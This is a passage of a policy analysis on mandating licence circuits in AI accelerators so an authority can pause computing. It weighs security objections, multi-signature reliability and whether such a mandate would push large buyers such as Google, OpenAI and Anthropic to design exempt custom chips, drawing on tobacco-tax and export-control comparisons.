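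The most sensible rule would probably combine the two approaches. Every covered chip would contain the same small set of blocks for checking signatures and counting down the allowance. Each designer would choose which operations those blocks controlled, and would have to prove that the chip stayed within the common limit when it had no valid permission. Google and Cerebras could then use very different layouts, but neither would design the part that checks whether a permission is valid.

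### The security objection

Attackers could target any circuit that can stop a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised this objection to the original version of the Chip Security Act, which called for a study of ways to disable smuggled chips. The center argued that governments, armed forces, hospitals and essential infrastructure would use the same chips, and that an attacker who found a flaw could disable them all. Older chips might keep the flaw for as long as they ran.

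Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Officials repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone used the chip.

A licence circuit is less vulnerable than Clipper in some ways. It does not have to give anyone access to data, its design can be public, and it has no "off" command. Someone who stole the authority's key could use it to keep chips running through a pause, but not to shut them down. To cause an outage, an attacker would have to block the permissions or destroy the keys. Petrie proposes making permissions last for days, keeping backup keys in several places, and, if necessary, delivering permissions by satellite or on a storage device.

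These replies do not cover a mistake in the circuit. Petrie concedes that a faulty block could stop legitimate work, and says designers can manage the risk as they do for other parts of a chip. But most of those parts, unlike the licence circuit, are not designed to stop the chip from working. If a fault in the hardwired logic appeared after Google had installed a million TPUs, no update could remove it. The center's warning about old chips applies most strongly here, and is a reason to test the circuit for a long time on small batches before any law requires it.

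Embedded blocks also have to send random numbers out of the data centre, which worries operators who keep their machines off the internet. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes. A dated permission like Buterin's needs no outgoing message, so an operator could receive it over a one-way link, but it protects less well against reuse.

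Stopping a chip completely may also do more harm than the emergency requires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* objects that a full kill switch disrupts every other job on the same system, and proposes slowing the chip only when necessary. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some work without a licence, such as small clusters or approved programs. This would protect a hospital that rents Google's computers. But they admit that it would be hard to force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline. A company that designed its own chips would also know better than anyone where the baseline's limits were loose.

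Ansari sees the main objection to remote disabling as political, because many states would not accept one government's power to switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues agree that a worldwide system could invite abuse. They would require several major states to approve the rules, and they expect states to agree to such a system only if governments come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology.

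Sharing the power creates a reliability problem. Suppose three bodies sign each week, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing a week because of a technical fault. If the chips need all three signatures, as in Buterin's scheme, they would stop by accident in about 3 per cent of weeks, or once every eight months. If any two are enough, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, or once in 65 years, but no single body could then start a pause, and a thief would need only two keys to keep the chips running. The authority could instead keep the three-signature rule and issue a two-week permission every week. One missed signature would then not stop the chips, but a deliberate pause could take up to two weeks to begin.

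## Whether a mandate would push large buyers to design their own chips

A company that did not want its data centres to depend on an outside authority's signature could look for chips that ran without one. If a licensing mandate treated custom chips more gently than merchant chips, the company might design its own, and the mandate would then enlarge the class of chips it missed. This argument needs four premises:

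1. A licence makes a chip less valuable to its buyer.
2. Custom chips escape the duty or carry a weaker one.
3. Large buyers can afford to switch.
4. They can switch before lawmakers close the gap.

Custom chips escape a rule that applies only to Nvidia and AMD, or only to chips sold to outside customers, but not one that covers every fast chip at the foundry and in the data centre. The argument's other premises depend on money and time.

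### When switching pays

Suppose a company needs N chips of one generation. By replacing a merchant chip with its own design it saves s dollars per chip, and it also avoids a licence burden of b dollars per chip. If the design costs F dollars, switching pays when:

N × (s + b) > F

For example, suppose a company needs 500,000 chips, designing its own would cost $1 billion, and the licence is its only reason to switch. A licence burden above $2,000 per chip would then make switching worthwhile.

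Published design costs are lower than $1 billion. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI processor at more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre process, with projections above $700 million at 3 nanometres. Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* cites industry sources who put it at roughly half a billion dollars. At $700 million, the tipping point for a company that needs 500,000 chips falls to a burden of $1,400 per chip. That volume is realistic for a big programme, since Epoch AI estimated that Google received more v6e chips than that in a single quarter. A company that needed only 50,000 chips would not switch until the burden reached $14,000 per chip, more than half the price of an H100.

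The burden itself has to be estimated, because nobody has ever bought a chip with a licence circuit of this kind. Most of it is the risk of a pause. If a chip earns $20,000 a year, which is an assumption, the expected loss is the chance of a pause during the chip's life, times the length of the pause, times $20,000:

| Chance of a pause | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
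| 1% | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| 5% | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The $20,000 figure could be too low. Cherney and Hu report in *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That would come to about $68,000 a year per chip if the payment covered only the 220,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 site. The deal covers capacity across SpaceX's clusters, so the actual cost per chip is presumably lower.

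If making the circuit adds $500 per chip, or 2 per cent of an H100's price, the total burden rises to $1,500 per chip for a buyer who expects a 5 per cent chance of a one-year pause. That is just above the $1,400 tipping point. So if the rule exempted custom chips, a buyer of half a million chips could justify a new design solely to avoid the licence, even if it thought a pause was unlikely.

This estimate could be much too low or much too high. Exempt chips would be worth most while licensed chips were stopped. If the price of computing tripled during a pause, avoiding the 5 per cent risk of a one-year pause would be worth $3,000 per chip instead of $1,000. But a government alarmed enough to stop Nvidia's chips might order the owners of exempt chips to stop too. A buyer who thought this likely, and would obey, would gain little from switching.

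The calculation changes if custom chips carry a burden as well. With b₁ for the burden on a merchant chip and b₂ for the burden on a custom chip, switching pays when:

N × (s + b₁ − b₂) > F

If the two burdens are equal for the same amount of computing, they cancel, which leaves N × s > F, the comparison that companies already make today. The burdens are compared by amount of computing because a company may need several small custom chips to replace one large merchant chip. A uniform mandate may slightly discourage self-design, because the designer has to pay for a review and a company that expects less profit from AI computing will buy fewer chips over which to spread the fixed cost.

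### The reasons buyers already have

Large buyers began designing chips long before anyone proposed a licence. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists the usual motives: cutting costs, meeting demand and depending less on Nvidia. (Jalapeño is the chip OpenAI has developed with Broadcom.)

Even without a mandate, Nvidia's prices give large buyers a strong motive to design their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and $60.1 billion of sales to hyperscalers. If Nvidia earned its average margin on those sales, its gross profit from hyperscalers that quarter was about $45 billion, enough to pay for 64 chip designs at $700 million each.

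Epoch's prices suggest a saving of about $21,000 per chip, the difference between an H100 and a v6e. At that saving, a $700 million design pays for itself after about 33,000 chips without a licence burden. A burden of $1,500 per chip would lower that number to about 31,000. It would change the decision only for a company that needed between 31,000 and 33,000 chips.

The true saving is probably smaller, given that hyperscalers still spend $60 billion a quarter at Nvidia. The comparison leaves out software, weaker performance in practice, the risk that a design fails, and the limited supply of what is needed to make chips. If the true saving is nearer $3,000 per chip, a company breaks even at about 233,000 chips without the licence and 156,000 with it, so the licence could influence many more decisions. It matters most to buyers who are already near the point where designing their own chips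 is worthwhile.

Custom chip programmes carry a considerable risk of failure. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) attribute part of that chip's cost advantage to Broadcom's margins, which they call high but lower than Nvidia's. They cite Meta and Microsoft, whose much longer efforts they say have yet to succeed, as proof that cost is only part of the problem. If half of all designs failed, a company would pay the fixed cost of two designs for each one that worked.

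The second motive is to secure supply. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its processors would be in short supply through 2027, and Cherney and Hu describe a custom chip as a possible hedge for Anthropic. Anthropic has begun hiring a design team but plans to keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Companies also want chips that suit their own work. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's data centres are limited by electricity rather than money, so OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to produce as much output as possible per watt.

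None of these companies cites a licensing mandate as a reason for designing its own chips. The number of custom chips was already rising for other reasons, so a further rise after a mandate took effect would be weak evidence that the mandate caused it. Stronger evidence would be a company starting its first chip programme soon after the terms became known, or a merchant supplier starting to call its products custom.

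### How fast a buyer could switch

OpenAI's programme shows how quickly a rich newcomer can design a chip. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, the point at which the final layout goes to the foundry. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months. Both are shorter than the 18 months to two years a custom chip usually takes to design, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom saved time by reusing circuits from earlier projects, and OpenAI used its own AI models for parts of the work.

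Tape-out came in November 2025, but most of the output is due at the end of 2027. The fastest recent case will therefore have taken nearly three and a half years from the first hiring to chips in large numbers.

OpenAI's engineers got the software working faster than sceptics of custom chips might have expected. They started from scratch and had several large models running after about three months with the finished silicon. They wrote the code for individual operations almost at the level of machine instructions, with up to about 3,000 lines for each operation, and increasingly left this work to Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The performance figures come from OpenAI, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory.

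All of those tests were inference. Jalapeño isn't meant for training new models, so Axios concludes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. A developer in its position could keep serving customers on exempt chips during a pause, which would be worth a great deal of money, but would struggle to train a successor to its best model. (The export threshold would cover Jalapeño anyway. The newest version performs 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 53,600.)

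To get a training chip sooner, Anthropic discussed buying MatX, a start-up whose founders worked on Google's TPU, for roughly $7 billion. The talks later turned to a partnership. Spread over 500,000 chips, $7 billion is $14,000 per chip, although a company that buys a design team expects it to produce more than one generation. The price Anthropic considered suggests that time and experienced engineers are harder to get than the roughly $500 million a design costs.

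Factory capacity is scarce as well. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports shortages of TSMC's two most advanced processes and of CoWoS, its method of joining processors to high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia and Apple take most of the supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that customers wanting more than their original allocation may pay up to 25 per cent extra. Memory is hard to get too. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

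A new designer would join the back of this queue. Established programmes are better placed to get capacity, and Chen says Amazon's chip unit has recently gained 3-nanometre capacity because it is sending TSMC more designs. If a mandate moved orders from Nvidia to custom chips, TSMC could move capacity with them over time, so the shortage would slow the shift without ruling it out.

The quickest way for a company to get exempt chips would be to buy or rent another company's rather than design its own. Anthropic already plans to buy $36 billion worth of Google's TPUs. If the mandate left out TPUs, Google would probably gain customers long before those customers could finish their own chips. The main limit would be how many TPUs Google could get made.

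CSIS estimates that major design changes take two to three years from concept to validation. Nvidia would need about that long to add a licence circuit, so a start date that is fair to Nvidia would give every other designer the same amount of time to prepare an exempt chip. If lawmakers closed this gap in the law later, the change would come too late for the chips made in the meantime.

### When a rule covers one product and spares its substitute

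US tobacco taxes are a well-documented case. In 2009 Congress raised the tax on cigarettes and set equivalent rates for small cigars and roll-your-own tobacco (loose tobacco for making cigarettes), but left pipe tobacco at a much lower rate. *Tobacco Taxes* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, finds that roll-your-own fell from about 78 per cent of the combined market for roll-your-own and pipe tobacco in 2008 to 5 per cent in 2024.

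Manufacturers could sell very similar tobacco as pipe tobacco instead of roll-your-own because the law defines both products by their appearance, packaging, labeling and suitable use, and gives no physical feature that separates them. Smokers had not taken up pipes, and one expert told the auditors that the labels seemed to change "overnight". An earlier GAO report, *Tobacco Taxes*, found that monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds to more than 3 million between January 2009 and September 2011, while those of roll-your-own fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000.

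Small cigars were defined physically, as weighing no more than 3 pounds per thousand, but that did not protect the tax either. Their sales also fell, while monthly sales of large cigars rose from 411 million to more than a billion.

The tobacco comparison is limited, because a new label costs almost nothing and a new accelerator costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a mandate that exempted custom chips would encourage relabelling too. Nvidia could slightly alter an accelerator for Meta, let Meta's engineers choose a few features, and call it Meta's custom chip. Google could lease TPUs to outside customers instead of selling them. Either would be far cheaper and faster than designing a new chip, so relabelling is probably a bigger danger than many more companies starting to design chips.

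The tobacco case also shows how long a gap can last. The auditors recommended equal tax rates for pipe and roll-your-own tobacco, but Congress had still not passed them by July 2025, 16 years after the change.

### What export controls show

US export controls are the closest test of whether restricting chips changes who designs them. CSIS says Beijing used earlier controls to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese chip designers. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large Chinese orders had not arrived and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

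US export controls strengthened the case for Chinese chips, but it is hard to say by how much, because China already wanted its own chip industry. Alibaba, a Chinese hyperscaler, announced an AI chip in 2019, three years before the United States restricted sales of advanced accelerators to all of China.

An export ban is also a much heavier burden than a licence. A Chinese company that can't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chip loses the whole benefit immediately, while a licensed chip runs at full speed until a pause that may never come. The Chinese government also pays part of the fixed cost, and Chinese foundries can make chips that a US rule doesn't reach. A licence should therefore affect an American hyperscaler that uses TSMC far less than the ban affects Chinese buyers.

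A foreign government might see a licence as closer to a ban. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied this. Under a licensing mandate, it would be roughly true that every covered chip could be disabled remotely, and a buyer who did not trust the signing authority would have good reason to look for alternatives. CSIS compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently decided against or reconsidered, partly over American control of its software but also because of price and a wish for independence.

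Industry lobbyists make the same prediction about a much milder rule. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council argues that if Congress required location tracking, Chinese firms would advertise their chips as free of it. The council's members sell American chips and cloud services, and Flynn names no chip buyer that has switched for this reason. His argument also concerns buyers who would turn to Chinese suppliers, since very few foreign governments or companies could design an accelerator themselves.

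### What equal coverage leaves open

Even if the law treated every chip alike, a company might still value control over its own licence circuit. There are legitimate reasons for this, since a designer can fix faults sooner and plan restarts around its own network. But a company that also held the firmware keys might hope to keep its chips running through a pause. If it expects a pause to lose it $4,000 per chip and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of doing so undetected, its own chip is worth $1,000 more to it than Nvidia's. Over half a million chips, that comes to $500 million, about the price of a design. Weak review would therefore give large buyers a reason to design their own chips even under equal coverage. Large penalties would remove that reason, provided that inspectors had a fair chance of catching the company.

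Companies can also ask for exemptions. A hyperscaler could point out that its chips never leave its own buildings and ask for the self-certification that the Chip Security Act would allow, although an inventory would not show that the chips had stopped running. At $1,500 per chip, an exemption would be worth $750 million to a buyer of 500,000 chips, enough to justify a great deal of lobbying.

A buyer would gain very little by moving its design team abroad. TSMC would need the same certificate for a chip designed in Dublin as for one designed in California, and the operator would still need permission to run it. CSIS expects designers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to distrust American chips, but those designers would also need an advanced foundry. Relocating would avoid the mandate only if manufacturing also moved beyond its reach, which at present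 means to China, or if the data centre moved to a country that doesn't enforce the operating rule.

Stockpiling is harder to prevent. Any chip that left the factory before the start date would have no licence circuit, so buyers would want their orders early. Storing those chips unused would cost more than complying, because a $25,000 accelerator with a useful life of five years loses about $5,000 of its value in a year on the shelf, more than three times the $1,500 burden. Buyers would do better to use the early chips immediately and keep them longer than usual.

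Tom's Hardware reports that demand for Nvidia's products already exceeds supply, so large buyers could not bring forward as many orders as they liked. While factories run at full capacity, a rush of early orders mostly changes who gets the chips. But capacity is growing. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027.

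Ordinary production during a long notice period would matter more than hoarding. If Congress passed a mandate at the end of 2026 and it took effect in 2030, Google alone would receive 38 to 42 million TPUs before then, according to Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast, and none of them would need a licence circuit. That is at least seven times the number of TPUs Google had bought by September 2025.

A shorter notice period would reduce that number, but designers need time to build the circuit. A law could instead require a certified circuit in any layout that reaches a foundry more than 18 months after the law passes, and limit how many chips foundries can make from older layouts. The limit would have to cover dies as well as finished chips, or a company could stockpile uncertified dies and have them packaged years later. Chips already in use would still need a firmware licence or a retirement date.
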